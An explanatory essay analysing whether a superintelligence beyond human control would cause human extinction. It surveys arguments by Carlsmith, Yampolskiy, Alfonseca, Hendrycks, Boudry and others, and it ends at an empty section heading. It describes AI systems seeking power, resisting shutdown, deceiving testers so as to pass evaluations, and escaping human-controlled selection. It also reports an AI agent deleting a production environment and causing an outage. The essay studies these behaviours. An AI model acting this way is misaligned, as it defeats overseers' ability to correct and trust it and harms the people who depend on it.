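# Would a superintelligence beyond human control eliminate humanity?

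## What does it mean to lose control of a superintelligence?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Nobody has built one, though several companies openly aim to. People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct it, restrain it or shut it down. Many researchers expect that to happen with a superintelligence, and many of them also predict that it would then kill everyone. These are separate predictions, though they often appear together and are easy to confuse. The second requires several premises beyond the first, most of them about what the system would be trying to do.

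### Goals and self-government

An agent's final goals are the things it values for their own sake. Its instrumental goals are the things it pursues because they help it achieve other goals. For example, someone who buys a plane ticket to New York wants the ticket only because it will get them there.

An AI system is self-governing in the ordinary sense if it acts on its own decisions without effective human direction. To be self-governing in a stronger sense, it must also be able to revise its final goals. A coding agent that decides which files to rewrite to complete a task somebody gave it is at most self-governing in the ordinary sense. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a related distinction between a "system", which someone deploys to reach a goal, and an "entity", which sets goals. They would count an AI as an entity once its behaviour is sufficiently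 goal-directed, which is a much weaker condition than rewriting its final goals.

A misaligned system has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend and would not want. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even a system which put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. We therefore do not learn much about how dangerous a superintelligence is from knowing that it is misaligned.

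Two theses about goals recur throughout the debate, both best known in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wording. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of an AI whose programmers want it to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will not convince it that winning is the right thing to do. The thesis is about what is possible in principle. Carlsmith notes, crediting David Chalmers, that high intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice.

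The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Researchers dispute how strong a version of the thesis is true.

### Four outcomes

Writers on AI risk often conflate four outcomes: loss of control, disempowerment, mass death, and extinction. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to decide their collective future, whether or not anyone dies. It can happen through a takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. Extinction means the death of every human being. Each of the first three outcomes can occur without the next.

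People could lose control of an AI system without being disempowered. Carlsmith imagines a system that has made so many copies of itself that people could not destroy them all without shutting down the internet or wrecking every existing computer. They have fully lost control of the system, but they may still have working governments and armies, and they may manage to confine it to some domain or strike a bargain with it, sharing power rather than losing all of it. Carlsmith considers this situation dire and doubts that it would be stable for long.

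Humanity could be disempowered quietly, without mass death. Governments, banks and courts might hand one decision after another to AI systems until there was no realistic way to take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a permanent loss of this kind as an endpoint in its own right, compatible with survival and even with material prosperity. Chimpanzees are in a roughly similar position. They still exist, but their future as a species depends largely on what humans decide.

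Mass death does not always lead to extinction. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, and the population eventually recovered. People live all over the world in very different circumstances, and survivors adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that an argument for extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, not just that a disaster would be enormous. The plague is an imperfect comparison because a superintelligence, unlike a bacterium, might search for survivors.

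Published definitions of loss of control tend not to separate these distinctions clearly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared several and found no agreement on how capable the AI must be or on whether people could later regain control. Some definitions also include harm. One from the research organisation RAND includes "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences", while the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, requires only that advanced AI operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it.

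Stix and colleagues sort loss of control into three degrees by severity and persistence: "deviation", which is easy to contain; "bounded" loss of control, which is hard but possible to contain; and "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the example. They leave out disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. The scheme may well help officials rank emergencies. But using it to argue that strict loss of control would lead to extinction is circular, because the definition already includes extinction.

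### Losing control when no AI gains it

Most of these definitions concern control of an AI system. Chin and colleagues define control in general, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, a farmer is in control if he can decide to feed his family and then do it.

Control in this sense requires several things at once. Someone must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The people or machines doing the work must have goals that fit the overall goal well enough. And there must be enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arise, a condition Chin and colleagues take from cybernetics, where it is called "requisite variety".

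An AI system can break any of these without taking charge of anything. In December 2025, an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon Web Services. Chin and colleagues report that this caused a regional outage of more than 13 hours. The company and its customers lost control of things they cared about, but Kiro did not gain it. Courts face a slower version of the problem. Generative AI makes fake evidence easy to produce, but checking it still takes a lot of work. A court with more fakes than it can examine is losing its ability to serve its purpose, even though no AI has taken it over. So control is not a fixed quantity that AI must gain whenever humans lose it, and both can lose it at once.

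Losing control of something doesn't automatically lead to harm. When a thermostat breaks, it no longer controls the temperature, but the people in the house don't necessarily freeze. Chin and colleagues also think that humanity might keep control of what it cares about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. They observe that people often write as if losing control of AI leads to losing control of everything else, though it isn't always clear how it would.

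Their definition covers even deadlocked parliaments and skidding trucks, so a case can meet it without showing anything about a superintelligence. A superintelligence outside human control could also do far more than a faulty coding agent can. The definition does establish that "humans have lost control" and "an AI has gained control" are different claims, and the argument for extinction depends on the second.

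### From loss of control to extinction in seven steps

With everything written out, that argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Someone builds a superintelligence. *(Capability)*
2. Nobody can correct it, restrain it or shut it down. This is loss of control. *(Capability)*
3. Its final goals are not the ones its developers intended, and they give human welfare little or no weight. *(Goals)*
4. It seeks power over humans as a means to those goals. *(Goals)*
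5. It gets that power, and humans can no longer decide their future. This is disempowerment. *(Capability)*
6. It uses the power in ways that kill people on a vast scale, whether as a means to something or as a side effect. *(Goals)*
7. The deaths reach every last person, because the system is able to reach them all and has no reason to stop short. This is extinction. *(Both)*

Some researchers believe they have proved that humans could never control a superintelligence. Such a proof would establish step 2 but would not affect the case for steps 3, 4 and 6.

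Step 2 also depends on a superintelligence's goals, although the label suggests that only capability matters. A superintelligence that did not mind being switched off would be easy to switch off, however clever it was. When people call a superintelligence uncontrollable, they often mean that nobody could control it *if it resisted*, and whether it would resist depends on its goals.

The most careful published version of the argument covers only part of this ground. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, each conditional on the ones before. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. These systems need not be full superintelligences. The table lists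 the premises with Thorstad's labels.

| Premise | Claim | Concerns | Step above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes technically possible and affordable | Capability | 1 |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Human motives | 1 |
| Alignment Difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | Goals | 3 |
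| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | Goals | 4 |
| Disempowerment | This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Capability | 2 and 5 |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | A value judgement | None |

Carlsmith, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, uses "existential catastrophe" in the last premise to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. People could survive such an event. The premise is a judgement about how bad disempowerment would be, and it could be true even if nobody died. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that an AI might find it useful to harm people who threatened its plans or competed with it for resources, but none of the six premises depends on that.

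*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the same argument into more parts. It lists goal-directedness as a separate precondition, meaning that a system pursues goals consistently over long periods. Its argument also goes from permanent disempowerment to existential catastrophe without claiming that humans would go extinct. Anyone who cites these arguments to show that everyone would die needs separate support for steps 6 and 7.

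### Who makes the inference

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) surveys expert statements and sorts them into three camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect that the first actor to build advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economic and political order. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and that humans could not survive this. The argument for the second claim is that most goals a superintelligence might have would require abundant energy and computing infrastructure, so at some point it would divert to its own use the resources people need to live, for instance by covering the Earth's surface with data centres.

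Amadori and colleagues say that nearly every expert who thinks superintelligence is feasible soon agrees that humans could not control one if they built it before solving alignment. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to act in accordance with its operators' goals. The dominance camp expects a solution in time. The two camps therefore disagree much more about what goals a superintelligence would have than about how powerful it would be. The survey quotes Holden Karnofsky, who says AI could defeat all of humanity "if (for whatever reason) it were pointed toward that goal".

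Amadori and colleagues use the word "extinction" more loosely in their survey. They concede that some scenarios in the extinction doctrine leave humans alive, under permanent subjugation or after the collapse of civilisation. They keep the name because extinction is the most common prediction and because they consider the other outcomes comparably grave and irrevocable. They attach seven quotations to the claim that humanity would die out, but two of these, one from Stuart Russell and one from Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, predict only a loss of control. Others in the same camp distinguish loss of control from extinction. The researcher David Dalrymple, whom the survey also quotes, put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and human extinction ten to twenty years away.

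In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview programme. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The most common reason for pessimism, given in 14 chains from 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans, so these speakers do state a premise about its goals. In another 11 chains, the danger was that technology outpaces human oversight.

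The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy comes closer to the bare inference. In the abridged version of his argument that Koçak and colleagues print, he argues that nobody can guarantee safety from a superintelligence because bug-free, permanently secure software is impossible. He adds that existential risks allow no second chance. None of his eight premises is about what the superintelligence would want. They are enough for his conclusion that safety can't be guaranteed, but they would not be enough to predict that everyone dies.

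Gaps of this kind are normal in speech. Across all the topics in the study, 76% of conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise. The study covered only guests on a single podcast, and language models reconstructed their arguments, though two human reviewers checked 200 of the reconstructed chains and found nothing invented.

When Koçak and colleagues paired optimists on existential risk with pessimists, about two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causes and forecasts, and only 11% were over values. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and one of the best-known sceptics, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether dangerous capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Other optimists argue that AI lacks the drives that would move it to harm anyone, because it is designed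 by people rather than shaped by evolution. They see the fear of extinction as anthropomorphism, the attribution of human motives or feelings to something without evidence that it has them.

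## What would follow if humans could not control it?

Others share Yampolskiy's view that nobody could guarantee safety from a superintelligence. The most formal argument for this view comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer program can answer. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses this theory to argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021.

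### The computability argument

The argument builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Many individual cases are still easy, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends.

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program that takes in the state of the world and acts on it. Containing it means blocking it when it would harm people and letting it run otherwise. This requires a harm-checker, a procedure that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether running the program on that input would harm humans. They prove that no harm-checker can exist.

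1. Suppose that somebody has built a harm-checker.
2. Take any program, T, and an input for it. T runs sealed off from the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write another program, HaltHarm, which runs T and then, if T ever finishes, carries out an action that harms humans.
4. HaltHarm harms humans if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Asking the harm-checker about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops. This works for every T, so the harm-checker solves the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, the harm-checker cannot exist.

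For example, suppose T searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. To judge HaltHarm, the harm-checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. It would also have to settle every other conjecture that a program could refute by searching for a counterexample.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program a computer can run. They conclude that no program could contain it.

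### What the proof leaves open

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. An engineer only needs to check the program she is about to run, so she can do without a checker that works for every program. Researchers in formal verification already prove that particular programs behave correctly, including some used in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these techniques only work for very restricted programs, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. They may well be right, especially if developers train the system rather than write it line by line. But this is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't support, because the theorem doesn't rule out proving that one particular superintelligence is safe.

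The contradiction also depends on the harm-checker correctly identifying both harmful and harmless programs. It disappears if the checker may block any program it can't classify. The simplest such checker blocks everything, which is safe but useless. How much useful work a better one could allow is again a practical question.

Containment doesn't always require prediction, either. A guard could let HaltHarm run and cut the power when it reached the harmful action. Real harm is harder to recognise in time, and a superintelligence might hide its plans or disable the guard. Those are serious worries, but they concern its abilities and goals, not the halting problem.

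The proof barely depends on intelligence and applies equally to the software on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that people run billions of programs with no formal guarantee that none will set off a nuclear war, yet are confident for practical purposes that they won't. They write that it is not obvious whether people could be similarly confident about a superintelligence, and computability theory can't settle the question.

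"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" also uses Rice's theorem to argue that people may not even know when superintelligence has arrived. By that theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioural property, if some programs have the property and others lack it. But that also means no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever print the word "hello", and programmers can usually tell whether a particular program will.

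Finally, the proof rules out any general procedure for showing that superintelligences are harmful, as well as any for showing that they are harmless, because swapping the answers of one procedure would produce the other. The proof would still hold if almost every superintelligence were harmless, so the lack of a general guarantee of safety does not imply that harm is guaranteed.

### Yampolskiy's broader case

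In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) bases his argument on impossibility results from control theory, computer security, software verification and other fields. He applies them to what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe opportunity. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

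Yampolskiy argues that explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated control all fail to provide both safety and control with 100% certainty. His objection to explicit control is that an AI ordered to "Disobey!" would, paradoxically, disobey whether or not it followed the order. Delegated control gives humans no control to begin with. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control, and guarantee neither.

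The paradox shows that nothing, including a human employee, can obey every possible order. A passenger whose car can't obey "Disobey!" may still be able to stop it. Every manager and parent lacks full control, which is a much weaker condition than having lost control. So this part of the case doesn't even establish step 2 of the argument for extinction.

Yampolskiy's argument from intelligence is more persuasive. He sees no evidence that a less intelligent agent can control a more intelligent one indefinitely. A controller able to supervise a superintelligence would need to be about as intelligent, and it would then need to be controlled too. He puts the burden of proof on those who say control is possible.

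He also argues that humans could not predict a superintelligence's decisions, since anyone who could would be as intelligent as it is. But people can often predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing a chess engine cannot predict its next move but can be sure that it will win. If the most predictable thing about a superintelligence is that it will achieve its goals, what happens to humanity depends largely on what those goals are.

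Some people who expect extinction think that control may be possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known of them, rejects the claim that a friendly AI is impossible in theory. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he points out that the claim covers every possible mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. He thinks it more likely that the problem can be solved but that nobody will solve it in time.

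Yampolskiy writes that losing control to AI "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk"; it means that a superintelligence decides everything. In his example of a self-driving car that takes its passenger to the gym unasked, the passenger is not in charge but is in no danger. His argument for disaster adds the premise that safe designs are a tiny minority of possible minds, and that the first general AI will be close to a random draw from the designs that are easiest to build. That premise is about what AI systems would be like, and it needs its own defence, since developers do not choose training methods at random.

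### What certainty about control would leave unknown

Suppose, though, that Yampolskiy is right and that people are certain to lose control of a superintelligence. The chance of extinction would still be an open question:

P(extinction) = P(loss of control) × P(extinction given loss of control) + P(extinction by other routes)

"Other routes" covers every case in which humanity dies out without losing control of AI.

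Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anna and Ben each think loss of control is 50% likely. Anna thinks extinction would follow in 95% of cases, and Ben thinks 2%. Ignoring other routes to extinction, Anna's chance of extinction is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, and Ben's is 0.5 × 0.02, or 1%. Now both accept a proof that loss of control is certain. P(loss of control) becomes 1, and the term for other routes becomes zero, because no future remains in which people keep control. Anna's answer is now 95% and Ben's is 2%. The proof has doubled both numbers, but Ben still expects humanity to survive, and the two now disagree only about what happens after control is lost.

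The reason people expect to lose control also matters. If a superintelligence had fought off attempts to shut it down, that would be evidence that it wanted something and that humans were in the way, so Ben should raise his 2%. A theorem that humans cannot control a superintelligence gives him no such evidence, because it would apply equally to one that cared about people.

Humans could lose control in several ways. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions and stop overseeing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people could lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. There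 is no reason to expect extinction to be equally likely in all of these cases. Any single estimate of the probability of extinction given loss of control is an average over them, and two people may disagree about it simply because they have different cases in mind.

The risk of catastrophe by routes other than loss of control isn't negligible either. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. The machine obeys, so nobody has lost control of it, but the result could still be catastrophic. One such cult, Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. It made sarin and attacked people with it, and some of its members were trying to bring about the apocalypse.

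Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power a superintelligence confers, whoever wields it. He describes an "AI control fallacy", the mistake of assuming that controlling a superintelligence makes people safe from it. Inferring that a superintelligence would be deadly because it is uncontrolled is the opposite mistake, since control alone doesn't settle the outcome. However, Nielsen uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and his scenarios make a stronger case for mass death than for extinction.

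### The International AI Safety Report on consequences

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* listed the marginalisation and the extinction of humanity among the hypothesised outcomes of loss of control, but added that the consequences "would not necessarily be catastrophic". It drew an analogy with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly and in large numbers without causing the internet to collapse. The analogy shows that something can be impossible to eradicate and still be tolerable, but it is a weak guide to how a superintelligence would behave, because a computer virus doesn't make plans or invent new ways to attack.

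According to that edition, predictions about capabilities are not enough to justify concern about loss of control, because there must also be a reason to think that a system would use those capabilities towards detrimental goals. The edition also notes that researchers had described the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) omits the discussion of consequences and the virus analogy from its section on loss of control. The 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path" to regaining it, whereas the 2026 definition requires that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible", and the section concentrates on particularly severe scenarios. The 2026 edition still describes the scenarios as varying in severity, with some experts taking marginalisation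 or extinction seriously, and still treats a harmful propensity as a separate condition from capability, so these changes are not a new finding that loss of control is fatal.

It also reports that other experts find such catastrophic outcomes implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. These are reasons to think that people will keep control. They don't bear on the probability that Anna and Ben disagree about, which is how likely humanity would be to be eliminated if people lost control.

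*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition and states in a footnote that even the worst cases, where people cannot regain control, "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe". The futures it forecasts for these cases are still less than ideal, ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and would last indefinitely.

### Caution without prediction

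People who take extinction seriously can fairly reply that few of them infer it from uncontrollability alone. They also argue that most goals would lead a superintelligence to seek power, and that it would kill people in the process even if it had nothing against them. These premises need separate examination, but if they hold, extinction is likely once humans lose control, and they would have no further chance to intervene.

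They can also reply that they don't need to predict extinction. An aviation authority can ground a new aircraft because the manufacturer hasn't provided enough evidence that it is safe, even if the authority doesn't expect a crash. A superintelligence would put everyone alive at risk, so even a 1% chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths in a population of about 8 billion. Someone could reasonably refuse to build the system on those odds while thinking it 99% likely that humanity would survive. Yampolskiy's practical conclusions are largely precautionary in this way. He wants people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on some types of AI, and to be able to undo whatever they decide.

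The argument for caution still needs premises about outcomes. The lack of a guarantee is not enough by itself, because phone software has no guarantee either. Anyone making the argument has to give some reason to think that the chance of extinction is more than negligible, and weigh that chance against what people would give up by not building the system, such as cures for diseases. But the chance can be much lower than a prediction of extinction would require. Many people would consider Ben's 2% enough to justify caution, even though it is far too low to support telling them that they are going to die.

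The difference also affects what people should do if control is impossible. Yampolskiy writes that there is no such thing as partial safety for existential impacts. Yet he ends by urging more safety research, because people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts even if they never make it 100% safe. The second view makes more sense, because if extinction does not follow automatically from loss of control, work that makes a superintelligence less likely to harm people is worth doing even if nobody can ever switch it off.

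## Does the fear of elimination project human motives onto machines?

Anna thinks that humanity would go extinct in 95% of cases where people lose control of a superintelligence, so she needs some account of what it would want. Many sceptics suspect that people like her base that account on human motives. Humans with unchecked power have often conquered, enslaved and killed, so it is easy to imagine a machine doing the same. If the fear has no other basis, it is not evidence of how a machine would behave.

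### The case that dominance comes from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the passage in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). Pinker offers women as a counterexample to the idea that intelligent agents must turn into conquistadors, because they are highly intelligent and, he says, evolved without this defect.

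In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun use biology to argue that the fear projects human motives onto machines. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors and helped them reproduce, so people tend to associate it with a drive to dominate. Zador and LeCun offer elephants as evidence against this link. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Presumably the males are not much cleverer than the females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

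Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems never needed a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They still expect AI to cause harm, and even imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but under human command.

LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, has not softened his position. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an interview with him from October 2026. Later that month, LeCun told journalists in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, because current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These claims about capability don't help predict what a superintelligence would want if somebody built one.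 His older argument about motives still circulates. In November, Web3天空之城 (2026), in *杨立昆：超级AI会夺权统治世界吗？*, posted a video of him under a headline stating that the smartest people often have no wish to rule.

In an essay for the website Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry extends the charge from dominance to goals in general. He discusses HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that starts killing its crew when they plan to disconnect it. Boudry argues that the goals of living things all trace back to reproduction and persist from one situation to the next, and that an animal has to stay alive to achieve almost any of them. A chess program has a "goal" only in a looser sense. It chooses moves that tend to lead to checkmate, but it doesn't resist being unplugged just before it wins. Boudry thinks people credit the machine with the animal's drives because they use the same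 word for both.

In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry calls this ambiguity the crux of the debate. It makes the charge of projection much harder to dismiss, because the charge then applies even to arguments that don't involve hatred or ambition. Someone who imagines a superintelligence calmly making paperclips may still be assuming, without evidence, that it would pursue them as stubbornly as an animal pursues food.

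### From "need not" to "will not"

Zador and LeCun's inference has two premises:

1. In the creatures we know, drives to dominate and to survive came from natural selection.
2. Natural selection did not produce AI systems.
3. Therefore AI systems need not have those drives.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that a sufficiently intelligent machine must want to rule, but most of the leading writers who expect disaster don't think that. They accept the orthogonality thesis, which allows for highly intelligent machines whose goals have nothing to do with ruling. Boudry appeals to the same idea when he writes that intelligence is "orthogonal to goals and preferences".

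The argument also doesn't show that AI systems will not have such drives. Birds' wings evolved, but aeroplanes have wings too because engineers needed something to do the same job. Zador and LeCun say a sentient AI "wouldn't" want to take over the world. To support that claim, they would need to show that only natural selection could produce such a drive or equivalent behaviour.

### Indifference instead of hatred

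The best-known arguments for extinction derive the danger from a machine's objective rather than from human-like motives. Russell replies to Pinker and LeCun that a machine doesn't need a built-in desire for self-preservation. If it has an objective, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective otherwise. People disagree about how many objectives would have this effect, but the argument doesn't require the machine to fear death. Stephen Hawking made a similar point, quoted in Notre Dame Magazine's *Too Smart for Our Own Good?*: "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence."

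Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would cause human extinction, reject anthropomorphism even when it favours their own side. In their online supplement, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they dispute the claim that AIs will turn on humanity in revenge for years of unpaid work. They object that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness.

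Yudkowsky and Soares also reject what they call mechanomorphism, which is expecting an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. Such an AI would carry on blindly with its task, like a runaway lawnmower, and wipe out humanity without knowing that anyone would mind. They argue that an AI skilled enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it wouldn't care. They expect a superintelligence to be indifferent to people, and to kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else or as a step towards it.

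The main example Yudkowsky and Soares give is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Garry Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and a year later it won their rematch. It searched enormous numbers of positions to find moves that a human player would have needed intuition to find, and it did so without any passion for chess or desire to prove itself. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a machine can behave as though it wants to win without feeling anything like a human desire.

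But Deep Blue also supports Boudry's case. Its goal was limited to chess, and it would not have resisted being unplugged. The example shows that a machine can pursue a goal very effectively without human feelings, but not that it would keep pursuing the goal outside its task or after someone told it to stop. An argument from indifference needs a goal that persists in this way, and Boudry is right that writers often assume one without defending the assumption.

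His own case against persistent goals is weaker, because much of it is about what engineers ought to do. He writes that the goals in AI systems "should always be conditional and time-bounded", and suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero. He says it would be foolish to design an AI that resists its own maker. People who expect extinction would agree, but they worry that training will produce goals that nobody designed. Goals can also persist without having come from evolution. A company that wants an AI to run a factory for ten years has a commercial reason to build one that keeps its objective as circumstances change.

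### Natural selection among AI systems

The second premise may not stay true. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection could come to shape AI systems too. Selection can happen without DNA as long as there is variation (individuals differ), retention (new versions resemble old ones), and differential fitness (some variants spread more than others). AI systems can meet these conditions because companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

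Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to determine which AI agents spread. He argues that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better. Agents that deceive people, gain power and protect themselves would then spread at the expense of others. This could happen quickly, because software might go through many generations in minutes.

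Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, not a motive. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which spreads their own genes, though they don't intend this. He also counts an AI as behaving selfishly when it automates a task and leaves a human jobless. So his argument doesn't project human ambition onto machines. The outcome he emphasises is humanity losing control of its future, and he would need a further argument to show that this would lead to extinction.

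Whether selection favors honest agents depends on the environment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all agents are law-abiding and half only try not to get caught. If the second kind leaves 20% more copies than the first in each generation, it makes up about 86% of agents after ten generations. If inspectors catch so many of them that they leave 20% fewer copies instead, they fall to about 10%. Variation, retention and differential fitness are present in both cases, but the second environment rewards honesty.

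In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and his fellow philosopher Simon Friederich make essentially this objection. They argue that Hendrycks shows only that selection in the broadest sense applies to AI, and then draws conclusions that hold for *blind* selection. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people chose which dogs to breed and often killed the aggressive ones. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction. AI systems are still domesticated in this sense, since GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild.

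Competition between companies doesn't necessarily end this control. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the costs that followed the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed serious failures in its security. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its designers understand much less about how it works.

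Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People breed some dogs to be vicious, and an army might select AI systems for being lethal. An AI system could also "go feral" by copying itself without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems would be very dangerous. The spread of these systems might also be hard to reverse. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry points out that after centuries of fighting infectious disease, people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox.

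Two biologists and an AI researcher think Boudry is too relaxed. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because people can test only a complex AI system's outward behavior, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. That is true, but an advanced AI system, unlike a dog, might work out what its breeder is testing for and behave well only to pass the test.

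Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would deceive its breeders in this way only if it were already selfish, so the deception can't explain how selfishness evolved. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary argument. But even an unselfish system could have a reason to deceive its developers, because hiding a goal they would remove could help it achieve that goal. Boudry and Friederich allow for catastrophes that begin like this, but don't count them as Darwinian.

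Boudry adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts, so even feral AI might not eliminate humanity. But parasites usually need their hosts, and Hendrycks points out that AI systems could eventually stop depending on people, which would remove this restraint.

Blind selection may also not matter for long. Boudry and Friederich doubt that a superintelligence would leave its development to such a clumsy process when it could plan the changes itself. If they are right, what it became would depend on the goals it already had, and evolutionary theory would give little reason to expect either cruelty or kindness.

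### Motives learned from human writing

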